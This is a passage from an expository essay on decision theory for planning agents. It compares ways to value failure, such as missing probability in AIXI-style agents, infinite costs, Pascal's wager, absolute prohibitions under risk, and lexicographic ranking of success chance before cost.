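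Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the result as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, and its designers would not need to specify a forbidden act that triggers a shutdown. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to end its own operation. Another difficulty is that their theorem about seeking death applies to an agent that knows which actions are fatal, and a learning agent may be mistaken about this.

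### The perilous example

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which the danger is uncertain. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 50% chance of ending everything before its reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

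An agent that always plays safe gets 1 at every step, for a total value of 1. One that always takes the risk is still alive to collect its reward at step t with probability (1/2)^t, so its value is

2·(1/2·1/2 + 1/4·1/4 + 1/8·1/8 + …) = 2·1/3 = 2/3.

The safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards, which makes them −2 and −1, reverses the ranking. The safe policy loses the full 3 and is worth −2. The risky policy loses 3 only at the steps it survives to, which carry a third of the total weight, so it loses 1 and is worth −1/3.

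| Safe and risky rewards | Reward when dead | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |

In the bottom row, death shifts along with everything else, and the safe policy leads by 1/3, as it did at the start. The two policies tie in the row with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting slightly more than 0.5 is therefore enough to make the agent prefer the risk, although both rewards are still positive and death is still the worst outcome. This is consistent with the theorem about avoiding death, which covers only certain death. Keeping all rewards above zero is thus a weak safeguard, because the agent's caution depends on how far above zero the ordinary rewards lie. A designer who thinks of the reward scale as arbitrary may never have considered that distance.

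### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has to mean death, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may only have stopped predicting, while the world carries on. On this view, the agent does not know what the missing probability should be assigned to, so its beliefs are better described by a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing part over the possible continuations.

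The agent then needs a rule for choosing actions when its beliefs do not give a single expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities are not additive. In their setting, it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set would give. It can be calculated by assuming that every history that breaks off continues in the worst possible way.

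If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and the result is the same as under the death reading. In the perilous example, though, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so, as Wyeth and Hutter note, the risky policy's Choquet value is higher than its ordinary value. The missing two-thirds of the weight is now assigned a reward of 1 per step, which raises the policy's value from 2/3 to 4/3, above the safe policy's 1. Subtracting 3 from both rewards gives −5/3 for the risky policy and −2 for the safe one. The risky policy is still ahead, so shifting the rewards no longer changes the choice.

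But the choice now depends on which rewards the model lists as possible. If the designer adds a reward of 0 to the original list, the value of the risky policy falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy, even if no action ever yields that reward. If the designer adds −100, the risky policy looks much worse still. Failure is now valued at the lowest reward on the list instead of at a hidden zero, and the theory does not determine how low that reward should be.

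Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Ray Solomonoff's older alternative ignores the programs that stop predicting and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. In the perilous example, this would make the risky policy worth 2, as if the danger did not exist. Wyeth and Hutter see no standard way to redistribute the missing probability and leave open the search for a justified one. The same policy is therefore worth 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on how the designer interprets half a unit of missing probability at each step.

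The rest of their paper replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility function. Under the death reading, the designer must then assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one, which makes the value of ending at each point explicit. The function must also be continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. (This differs from the continuity axiom for preferences.) Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent that first acts at step t receives 1 − 1/t, and one that never acts receives nothing. Acting at step 10 yields 0.9, but waiting one more step always yields slightly more. Better calculation can remove the waiting trap in planning, but not this one, because it comes from the utility function itself.

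Wyeth and Hutter also find a computational advantage for the worst-case rule. If the utility function and the probabilities can be approximated from below, by estimates that only rise, so can the Choquet value. Under the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. A history that ends early may then be better than its worst continuation, so the reward collected so far is no longer a lower bound on the final total. The benefit is limited because the known method for approximating AIXI's behavior needs only a weaker property.

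### Leaving the impossible without a value

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, gives an impossible goal no utility at all. The agent ranks propositions, such as "I reach the far bank", and an action is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is the average over the different ways it could be true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the rule for two propositions A and B that cannot both be true:

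U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

A contradiction cannot be true in any way, so there is nothing to average. Broome writes that it has "no place in the preference ordering". Jeffrey's theory also excludes propositions that are logically possible but have probability zero. Its averaging axiom requires that if A is better than B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If B has probability zero, the formula gives "A or B" the same utility as A, whatever B's own utility is, which violates the axiom. Infinite values violate it too. If B were infinitely bad and had any positive probability, "A or B" would also be infinitely bad, and so no better than B. The theory therefore allows neither an infinite cost of failure nor a utility of zero for an impossible success.

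This approach is attractive because nobody has to compare things they believe cannot happen. Leonard Savage's better-known theory requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including contradictory ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of an option whose outcome, if the weather is cold, is drinking lemonade in hot weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, excludes such cases through a requirement it calls austerity, under which a model of an agent should contain only events that the agent considers possible. This fits Haddawy and Hanks's warning about impossible reference outcomes.

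The agent can still choose when the value of success is undefined. When the river is in flood, "I take the careful route" can still be true, but only in cases where the agent fails at a cost of 10. The agent can therefore rank its options by cost, as before, and stay where it is. Jeffrey's theory leaves the utility of reaching the far bank undefined. It still requires a utility for failure, which is possible, and that is the number the designer was originally looking for.

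Broome assigns zero utility to the proposition that is true whatever happens. A proposition then has positive utility if learning it would be welcome news, negative utility if it would be unwelcome, and zero utility if it would be neither. Suppose that, ignoring costs, crossing is worth one unit more than not crossing, and that the agent expects to cross with probability 0.8. Crossing then has utility 0.2 and failing to cross has utility −0.8. As the chance of crossing falls, the utility of failing rises towards zero, which it reaches when failure is certain. Certain failure is worth nothing in this sense, but only because the agent already expected it.

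The numbers are also less firmly fixed than in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. With Broome's zero, the same preferences fit any utility of the form

U′ = a·U/(c·U + 1)

where a is positive and c·U + 1 stays positive for every proposition, as long as the probabilities change to match. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the utilities of 0.2 and −0.8 become about 0.18 and −1.33, and the probability of crossing becomes 0.88. The agent's preferences alone cannot show whether it believes 0.8 or 0.88. The exception is an agent whose utilities have no upper or lower limit, for which only the usual changes of unit and zero remain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce does not consider this looseness a fault, since reasonable conditions on preferences should not be expected to settle a person's beliefs.

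Bolker argues that a person can omit any proposition they give probability zero. Broome accepts this for one person but points out that several people can share a list of propositions only if they agree on what is impossible. A single agent can have the same difficulty over time. If it was certain that there was no way across a river and then finds a ford, it needs a utility for reaching the far bank, which its earlier ranking did not contain. Ordinary updating on evidence cannot provide that utility either, because it never raises a probability from zero.

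## Counting failure as infinite cost

A route planner can avoid the difficulty with the newly found ford by treating places it cannot reach as infinitely far away. It records the distance to the far bank as the length of the shortest route there, or as infinity if no route exists. If someone then finds a ford that makes a three-kilometer route possible, the planner replaces infinity with three kilometers because the new distance is shorter.

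If a missing bridge counts as infinitely long, so does any route that needs it, because infinity plus any length is still infinity. Every complete route has a finite length, so a planner that minimizes length never chooses the impossible route while a complete one exists. The designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty is needed. With a penalty of 1,000 kilometers for a missing bridge, the planner could choose the impossible route over a real detour of 1,200 kilometers.

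### Dead ends the agent can avoid

The method still works under uncertainty if the agent can be sure of success. Kolobov and colleagues (2012) define a class of problems with dead ends but at least one policy that is certain to reach the goal from the agent's starting point. As in ordinary stochastic shortest path problems, a policy that might miss the goal must have infinite expected cost.

Suppose a safe road to the goal costs 10. A shortcut costs 1 but leads to a dead end with probability 0.1, and an agent in the dead end pays 1 per step forever. A planner that first estimates the cost of the dead end at 0 will prefer the shortcut. Each time it updates the estimate, though, it adds 1, because a step in the dead end costs 1 and leads nowhere new. After k updates, the shortcut's estimated cost is

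1 + 0.1·k

which is above 10 from the 91st update on. The planner then switches to the safe road and can stop considering the dead end.

Kolobov and colleagues show that this happens in general for planners that start with cost estimates that are too low and update only the states their current plan might visit. The estimates for dead ends grow without limit while the others settle at finite values, so the plan eventually avoids the dead ends. The planner doesn't have to calculate with infinity or identify the dead ends in advance. A planner that updates every state until the estimates stop changing would never finish, and Kolobov and colleagues knew of no way to detect this endless growth. Excluding unreachable states doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could reach the dead end by taking the shortcut.

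The estimates grow only because the agent keeps incurring costs after it fails. In the crossing example, it incurs no further cost, so the designer has to assign the infinite cost directly.

### Losses without a price

Infinite cost can also be defended on moral grounds, because no finite gain makes up for some losses. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers planning to scale Mount Everest, where failure can mean death, and suggest that people may place infinite value on their own lives. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) notes that some defenders of the sanctity of life also give life infinite value, so they consider a death worse than any amount of suffering.

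In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith explains how such a view leads to an infinite number. Suppose that a death is worse than any number of mild headaches, and that all the headaches are equally bad. If a death were only a million times as bad as a headache, a million and one headaches would be worse than a death. The same problem arises with any other finite number, so the death must be infinitely bad.

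One way to avoid this is to give each additional headache less weight. If the first has a disutility of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a death could have a disutility of only 2 and still outweigh any number of headaches. Smith objects that this values some people's well-being less than others'.

This argument concerns choices between outcomes that are certain, where an infinite cost gives the ranking its defenders want. An infinite cost causes difficulties when the agent can only make failure more or less likely.

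### When every option can fail

In the crossing example, neither route is certain to succeed. If failure has infinite cost, the expected costs are

Careful: 0.9·10 + 0.1·∞ = ∞

Quick: 0.8·1 + 0.2·∞ = ∞

Stay: 1·∞ = ∞

The agent has no reason to prefer either route to staying where it is, although staying is certain to fail. More generally, it is indifferent between a 1% and a 99% risk of failure, so it has no reason to accept any cost to reduce the risk from 99% to 1%. Yet it would accept any finite cost to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk to zero.

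Kolobov and colleagues recognize this problem in the Everest example. Every route carries some risk of death, so every policy has infinite expected cost. They therefore rank policies first by chance of success and use cost only to break ties.

Smith gives a medical example. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose between three drugs that all cure the disease. The probability of a fatal reaction is 0.2 for the first drug, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. The doctor should clearly choose the third, but if death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity. Expected-utility theory permits any option if no other option has a higher expected utility, so it permits all three drugs, and also giving no treatment at all. With a single infinite value for death, two deaths also count as no worse than one.

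### Pascal's wager

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for infinitely good outcomes. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a rational person should wager for God, which means living in a way that fosters belief. If God exists, the reward is infinite, and if not, the gains and losses are finite. For any positive probability p that God exists, the expected utility of wagering for God is

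p·∞ + (1 − p)·f = ∞

where f is the finite utility of wagering for God if God does not exist. The expected utility of wagering against God is finite.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) shows that Pascal's conclusion that one should wager for God does not follow even if all the premises are true. Tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads also has infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true of wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Even someone who goes out for a beer has some chance of eventually wagering for God. Every action therefore has the same infinite expected utility, and the theory gives no guidance. Hájek credits Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff with earlier versions of the objection.

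Hájek strengthens the objection with a principle called regularity, under which a rational agent gives probability zero only to contradictions. Regularity would also undermine the favorable case for infinite cost, because the agent must give a positive probability to a flood having washed away the safe road. If that would leave the agent in a dead end, the safe road has infinite expected cost too, and no option is certain to succeed. The planners that Kolobov and colleagues describe avoid this only because their models assign some failures a probability of exactly zero. Infinite cost can therefore stop giving any guidance if a designer changes the chance of a flood from 0 to 0.000001.

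One reply to Hájek adds a tie-breaking rule, such as George Schlesinger's proposal to choose the action with the highest probability of winning the prize. Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that it adds a premise to Pascal's argument. The same rule is the first half of Kolobov and colleagues' repair.

### The breach of continuity

The collapse of expected cost also conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Hájek and Jackson derive this conflict in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* for a person who prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing to be exactly as good as $1. But if salvation has infinite utility, any gamble with a positive chance of it is better than $1 and a gamble with no chance of it is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as $1.

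For infinite cost, the jump is at the other end. Take three outcomes: crossing at a cost of 1, crossing at a cost of 10, and failing. The agent prefers them in that order. Continuity requires some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a sure crossing at a cost of 10 and a gamble that gives it a crossing at a cost of 1 with probability p and failure otherwise. The expected cost of the gamble is

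p·1 + (1 − p)·∞

This is infinite for every p below 1 and equals 1 when p is 1. It is never 10, so the required probability does not exist.

People who believe that some losses can't be compensated may be willing to give up continuity. Smith notes that continuity isn't obviously a requirement on values, since many people think that no risk of a severe loss, however small, is worth taking for a minor benefit.

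Ordinary infinite costs also violate independence, which is harder to give up than continuity. The agent prefers crossing at a cost of 1 to crossing at a cost of 10. Under independence, it should still prefer the lower cost if a coin toss decides whether it crosses or fails. But both gambles have infinite expected cost, so the agent is indifferent. Giving up continuity therefore does not justify adding infinity to the scale and averaging as before. Smith points out that an agent that gives up only continuity has preferences that fit several utility scales in strict order of priority.

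A more exact kind of infinity can also break the ties. Hájek considers John Conway's surreal numbers, which include an infinite number ω that behaves like an ordinary number in arithmetic, so that ω/6 is less than ω/2 and ω/2 is less than ω. If failure costs ω, the expected costs in the crossing example become

Careful: 9 + 0.1·ω

Quick: 0.8 + 0.2·ω

Stay: ω

The agent now prefers Careful to Quick and Quick to Stay. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) gives a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a related number system with infinite values. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) instead replaces single utilities with relative ones. Hájek and Jackson explain that Bartha's basic quantity is a ratio comparing how far two outcomes lie from a third.

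Hájek objects that surreal numbers do not fit Pascal's theology, because Pascal believed that nothing could be better than salvation. If salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 is better. The objection doesn't apply to failure, since nobody needs to hold that a failure is the worst thing possible. Having larger infinities is even an advantage here, because two deaths can cost 2ω and so be worse than one.

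Another difficulty does carry over. Graham Oppy suggested that the probability of God's existence might be infinitely small. Surreal numbers include such probabilities, and a risk of 1/ω multiplied by a cost of ω gives an expected cost of 1. An agent that allows such probabilities may therefore accept an infinitely small risk of failure for a finite gain. For ordinary risks, it would still accept any finite cost, even a million units, to reduce its risk of failure from 0.1 to 0.099.

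### Infinite expected cost without failure

An infinite expected cost does not even imply that the agent might fail. Suppose the agent is certain to reach its goal, but the cost is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and in general 2^n with probability 2^−n. The probabilities sum to 1. The expected cost is

1/2·2 + 1/4·4 + 1/8·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

This is the St. Petersburg game with costs in place of winnings. The cost is always finite. It is 2 half the time and exceeds 1,000 only about once in 500 attempts. Yet an agent that minimizes expected cost is indifferent between this gamble and staying on the near bank forever.

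Under the formula u = g^C, the gamble has a positive utility. For g = 0.9, it is

1/2·0.9² + 1/4·0.9⁴ + 1/8·0.9⁸ + … ≈ 0.636

The agent values the gamble as much as a sure success at a cost of about 4.3. It prefers the gamble to the careful route (0.314) but not to the quick route (0.72). The formula g^C thus gives zero utility to an outcome with infinite cost, but positive utility to a gamble whose possible costs are all finite and average to infinity. Expected cost is infinite in both cases.

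This example needs infinitely many possible costs. In a model with finitely many states and fixed step costs, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and is certain to reach the goal has a finite expected cost. The reverse mistake can happen even in small models, as when the agent went over the waterfall at a total cost of only 1.

*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that every policy can have an expected utility that is undefined or minus infinity, even when every complete history has finite utility. Theеorem applies to a learning agent that, like AIXI, gives positive probability to every environment a computer program can simulate, and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. It assumes that utility has no lower limit and that, for any chosen level, a program can confirm from the beginning of some history that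 the history's utility will be below that level. If utility has no upper limit instead, the expected utility of every policy is undefined or plus infinity.

In the proof, de Blanc compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast losses grow. Expected utility is the sum of each environment's probability multiplied by its utility. Probabilities can keep falling further down the list of programs, but de Blanc assumes that a program can calculate a positive lower limit for each one. The largest losses that programs on the list can generate exceed 1 divided by this limit infinitely often, so infinitely many environments have a loss of at least 1 divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the expected loss, so the sum cannot converge to a finite value. A better policy can't prevent this, because these environments produce the same percepts whatever the agent does.

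Replacing the infinite cost of failure with finite but unbounded costs can therefore lead to the same collapse. Utilities of the form g^C avoid it because they always lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't apply to an ordinary planner with a finite list of outcomes. De Blanc considers the theorem's assumption that the agent cares only about its own perceptions philosophically questionable, as if a person cared about perceiving their family and friends but not about the people themselves.

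### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers face a similar problem with absolute prohibitions, which hold whatever the benefits of breaking them. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) asks how such a prohibition applies when nobody knows whether an act would violate it. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes their main example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be acting on purpose. If killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, it is unclear how sure the rescuer must be of the skier's guilt before shooting.

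Huemer considers three answers and argues that all of them fail. The first, which is the closest to an infinite cost, is to apply the prohibition whenever there is any chance of a violation. This would forbid almost everything. For example, a court could never convict anyone, because some doubt about guilt always remains. The second is to apply the prohibition only when a violation is certain, but then it almost never applies. The third is to set a threshold and forbid an act if the probability of a violation is above, say, 10%.

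Huemer's objection to thresholds, which Smith and Jackson also make, is that risks add up. Suppose two independent acts each have a 9% chance of a violation and large enough benefits to justify them. Each is permissible on its own, whether or not the agent performs the other. But the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.91² ≈ 0.17

so performing both is forbidden.

A defender of thresholds could reply that the agent should count the risks it has already taken, so that the first act makes the second impermissible. Huemer thinks this fails for large numbers of acts. Suppose the threshold is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001%. If a million convicted defendants each had that chance of being innocent, the probability that at least one was innocent would be over 99.99%. The prohibition would therefore rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large society.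 If each juror counted only the risks from their own past verdicts, the same evidence could be enough for one juror to convict but not for another.

Another reply applies the threshold to each person at risk, so that nobody may face more than a 10% chance of a rights violation. A court system could then satisfy the rule, because the risk to each person is small. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shooting because 10.1% exceeds the limit, but it permits destroying a city because each inhabitant faces a risk of exactly 10%, even though this is certain to kill a million innocent people.

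Some absolutists prohibit only intentional harm, not harm that an agent merely foresees. Huemer grants that this might help if people could be certain of their own intentions, but Smith and Jackson doubt that they can be. Even if they could, a person may intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent, so absolutists would still have to say how much doubt is acceptable. This reply also helps little with the crossing example, because the agent never intends to fail and the designer still has to evaluate failure as an outcome.

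Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. The objections to thresholds are strong, but they also apply to limits on risk that don't involve infinite value. For example, a designer who forbids an agent any single action with more than a 1% risk of failure still has to decide what to do about a long series of actions with a 0.9% risk each.

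### What everyday risks show

A common argument against infinite value appeals to ordinary behavior. Martin Smith discusses a person who drives to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, although there is a probability of about 0.00000001 that the drive will kill someone. If the driver maximizes expected utility, and staying at home carries no such risk, then the benefit of relieving the headache must be at least as large as the probability of a death multiplied by its disutility. On these assumptions, a death is at most about 100 million times as bad as a headache, so its disutility is finite.

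The assumption that staying at home is safe is doubtful. If staying also carries some risk of death, both options have infinite expected cost and the driver may choose either, so the drive alone is consistent with treating death as infinitely bad. But the same driver would refuse to play Russian roulette to spare a friend a headache, and an agent with ordinary infinite costs would have no reason to refuse. Together, these choices are evidence that the driver's preferences depend on the size of the risk. If driving is even slightly more dangerous than staying, ranking options strictly by their risk of death explains the refusal but not the drive.

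Another reply is that the driver ignores the risk because it is so small, so we can't infer from the drive how bad a death would be. Smith develops this reply from Chad Lee-Stronach's argument in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that strict moral priorities can guide choices under risk. With a threshold of 0.00000002, the agent would ignore the possibility of a fatal accident and could drive to the pharmacy, but would still refuse to accept a certain death to prevent headaches, however many. In *Deontological decision theory* (2022), Barrington agrees that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if agents ignore very small chances of violating a duty.

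Smith warns that ignoring small risks could leave an agent with no outcomes to evaluate. Suppose an agent picks a painkiller at random from 100 million pills, one of which is poisoned. The chance of picking the poisoned pill is below the threshold. But if the designer lists each pill as a separate outcome, so is the chance of every other outcome, and the agent would ignore them all. Smith proposes instead ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. Hájek and Jackson report Petra Kosonen's further objection that agents who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

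A defender of infinite value could also say that people are wrong to take such risks, since their behavior shows what they value, not what they ought to value. This is consistent, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. If death is infinitely bad and staying at home is completely safe, the agent must never drive, however great the finite benefit. If nothing is completely safe, every option has the same infinite expected cost, so that cost gives the agent no reason to avoid even Russian roulette.

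## Ranking the chance of success first and cost second

When every option may fail and failure has infinite cost, the usual fix is to compare the chances of success directly. The agent finds the policies with the highest probability of success and, if several tie, takes the one with the lowest cost. This ranking is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. In the crossing example no two options tie, so the agent takes the careful route regardless of cost.

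Kolobov and colleagues adopted this ranking in 2012 for cases such as the Everest climb, but it can also help when expected costs are finite. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) compares three policies. Two succeed with probability 0.95 and have expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The third succeeds with probability 0.05 and has an expected cost of −0.9, because its first step earns the agent 1 unit. An agent that minimizes expected cost chooses the third policy and fails 19 times in 20. An agent that ranks the chance of success first and cost second chooses the policy with an expected cost of 1.1.

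### The two-stage calculation

Kolobov and colleagues find the best policy in two stages, first maximizing the probability of reaching the goal and then minimizing cost. A slightly larger river problem illustrates the steps. The agent can now set out by boat, by raft or by swimming. The raft may drift to an island, and the state "Lost" is a dead end.

| Place | Action | Cost | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
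| Near bank | Boat | 5 | Far bank 0.8, lost 0.2 |
| Near bank | Raft | 2 | Far bank 0.6, island 0.4 |
| Near bank | Swim | 1 | Far bank 0.7, lost 0.3 |
| Island | Wade | 10 | Far bank 0.5, lost 0.5 |
| Island | Swim | 1 | Far bank 0.4, lost 0.6 |

The planner first finds P*(s), the highest probability of success from each state s. From the island, P* is 0.5, which wading achieves. From the near bank, the boat gives 0.8, the raft gives 0.6 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.8, and swimming gives 0.7, so P* is 0.8. If the problem contained loops, the planner would have to remove the traps at this point.

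Next, the planner keeps only the actions that attain P*. It keeps the boat and the raft as options on the near bank, and wading as an option on the island. It rules out swimming in both places, although swimming has the lowest cost.

The planner then changes the probabilities of the remaining actions. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), the new probability is

T(s, a, s′)·P*(s′)/P*(s).

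The raft's probability of reaching the far bank directly becomes 0.6·1/0.8 = 0.75, and its probability of drifting to the island becomes 0.4·0.5/0.8 = 0.25. The probability of reaching the far bank becomes 0.8·1/0.8 = 1 by boat and 0.5·1/0.5 = 1 by wading. The probability of reaching a dead end becomes zero because P* is zero there.

The remaining problem is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which the planner solves for the lowest expected cost. The cost is 10 from the island. The cost from the near bank is 5 by boat and 2 + 0.25·10 = 4.5 by raft. The agent therefore takes the raft, and wades if it ends up on the island.

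The new probabilities are conditional on success. Out of 100 attempts by raft, 60 reach the far bank directly and 40 reach the island, where 20 go on to succeed. So 80 attempts succeed, and a quarter of them go through the island, which gives the 0.25 above. Of the successful attempts, 60 cost 2 and 20 cost 12, for an average of 4.5. The planner has to discard the inferior actions first because their new probabilities would not sum to 1. For swimming from the near bank, they would sum to 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

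The second stage gives the agent a reason to hurry if waiting has a cost. Ranking policies only by their chance of success does not, because waiting can leave that chance unchanged. If waiting were free, the agent might still wait forever. Kolobov and colleagues exclude this case with the usual assumption that a policy that might miss the goal has infinite expected cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch does not need that assumption to evaluate a given policy, but the equations for finding the best policy require positive costs.

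Kolobov and colleagues found the two-stage method at least ten times slower on their benchmark problems than a single calculation with a finite penalty for failure. The gap was widest when success could be guaranteed. If a problem has no dead ends, the first stage starts with the correct success probability, 1 in every state, but the planner must still trace all the actions that look best to check for traps.

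### What failed attempts cost

Both 2012 versions of the ranking average the cost of successful attempts only. In 2017, Felipe Trevizan, Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch and Sylvie Thiébaux proposed a version that also counts the cost of failed attempts. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*. Under the ranking of Kolobov and colleagues, failed attempts do not count or, equivalently, have a cost of zero. In the 2017 version, a failed attempt accumulates cost until the target is out of reach, and the agent can then give up at no further cost.

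The versions give different results for the raft. Across all 100 attempts, 60 cost 2 and 40 cost 12, for an average of 6. The boat costs 5 whether or not it arrives.

| Version | Boat | Raft | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, successful attempts only | 5 | 4.5 | Raft |
| 2017, all attempts until lost | 5 | 6 | Boat |

Grover and colleagues' "equivalently" is correct for the ranking but not for the numbers. With a cost of zero for each failed attempt, the average cost over all attempts is 4 for the boat and 3.6 for the raft. Both are the figures in the first row multiplied by 0.8, the chance of success. Policies that reach the second stage always have equal chances of success, so the multiplication does not change their order.

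Failure therefore counts as zero again, which is the best possible score on a scale of costs. The agent can't exploit this by failing more often, because the first stage fixes the probability of success. But it can prefer a policy whose costs fall on the attempts that fail. Suppose two policies each succeed with probability 0.8. The first always costs 5, and the second costs 4.9 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails. Under the 2012 versions, the agent chooses the second policy to save 0.1 on each success, even though that policy's average cost over all attempts is about 204.

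Teichteil-Königsbuch argued in 2012 that the agent should ignore the cost of failed attempts because it can draw the agent towards failure, as in the example with the negative cost. That is a good reason to rank success first. But once the agent does so, cost can no longer lower its chance of success, and the argument gives little reason to ignore the money or fuel it spends on failed attempts. The 2017 version seems better wherever someone has to pay for the failures. The 2012 versions make more sense if failure is so bad that nobody would care what the attempt cost.

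### Lexicographic utility

Utility theory can accommodate this ranking by giving each outcome two utilities. The first is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the second is minus the cost. The agent averages each of them separately and compares the second averages only if the first are equal. If all costs count, the crossing example becomes

Careful: (0.9, −10)

Quick: (0.8, −1)

Stay: (0, 0)

Such an agent satisfies three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It can compare any two pairs of numbers, and its comparisons are transitive. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two options with the same third one shrinks their differences in chance of success and cost by the same proportion without changing the signs. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the agent follows its chosen route or stays, Careful becomes (0.45, −5) and Quick becomes (0.4, −0.5), so Careful still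 ranks higher.

Ranking the chance of success first and cost second violates continuity, much as an infinite cost does. A gamble between crossing at a cost of 1 and failing is worse than a sure crossing at a cost of 10 if the gamble has any chance of failing, and better if it has none. Unlike an ordinary infinite cost, this ranking satisfies independence, which is why it can distinguish Careful from Quick.

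The three versions of the ranking all fit this theory and differ only in the second utility. A failed attempt has a second utility of minus its cost in the 2017 version and zero in the 2012 versions. A designer who ranks the chance of success first must therefore still decide what failure is worth on the scale of costs.

Whether giving up continuity is acceptable depends on what the axiom is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility describes all rational preferences. An agent that ranks options by one utility and uses a second only to break ties is still consistent in the sense that its preferences never form a cycle. The more serious question is whether anyone has such preferences.

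### An unlimited price for success

Freire and Delgado state the main objection as a theorem. For any cost L, however large, and any probability δ, however small, there is a decision problem with two policies where the agent prefers the policy that costs over L more, even though it raises the chance of success by less than δ.

The proof uses a single decision between two actions. One is certain to reach the goal, and the other costs 1 and succeeds with a probability greater than 1 − δ but less than 1. The agent chooses the certain action whatever it costs, so that action's cost can be set above any L. If L is a million and δ is one in a million, the agent accepts a cost of more than a million units to remove a risk of failure smaller than one in a million.

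In their river problem, for example, a person can swim across or walk 10,000 meters to a bridge. Each move in the water takes a swimmer one square across with probability 0.8 and one square down towards the waterfall with probability 0.2. Suppose the waterfall is level with the starting point, crossing takes five moves, and the person walks 20 squares of one meter each before swimming. The swimmer goes over the waterfall only if 20 downstream moves come before five moves across, which has a probability of about 1 in 21 billion. Under the lexicographic ranking, the person still walks the other 9,980 meters to the bridge.

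Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, gives the example of a trip to the airport. Someone who follows this ranking would take a taxi at any price instead of a bus if the taxi were even infinitesimally more likely to arrive in time. They might also have to leave absurdly early. In an example from *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, by Crispino, Freire and Delgado, a person at home at 11 a.m. has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving at once succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving two hours later succeeds with probability 0.998. The ranking requires the person to leave at once, whatever else they could have done with the two hours.

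In the example, a difference of 0.001 in the probability of success determines the choice, though a real traveler could not estimate either probability that precisely. When success is uncertain and the designer estimates the probabilities from data, exact ties are unlikely, so an agent that considers cost only to break ties will rarely consider it. Rounding errors in the first stage could also eliminate an action that is actually tied for the highest probability. A planner can treat nearly equal probabilities as equal, but this slightly weakens the strict priority of success over cost.

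### The case for strict priority

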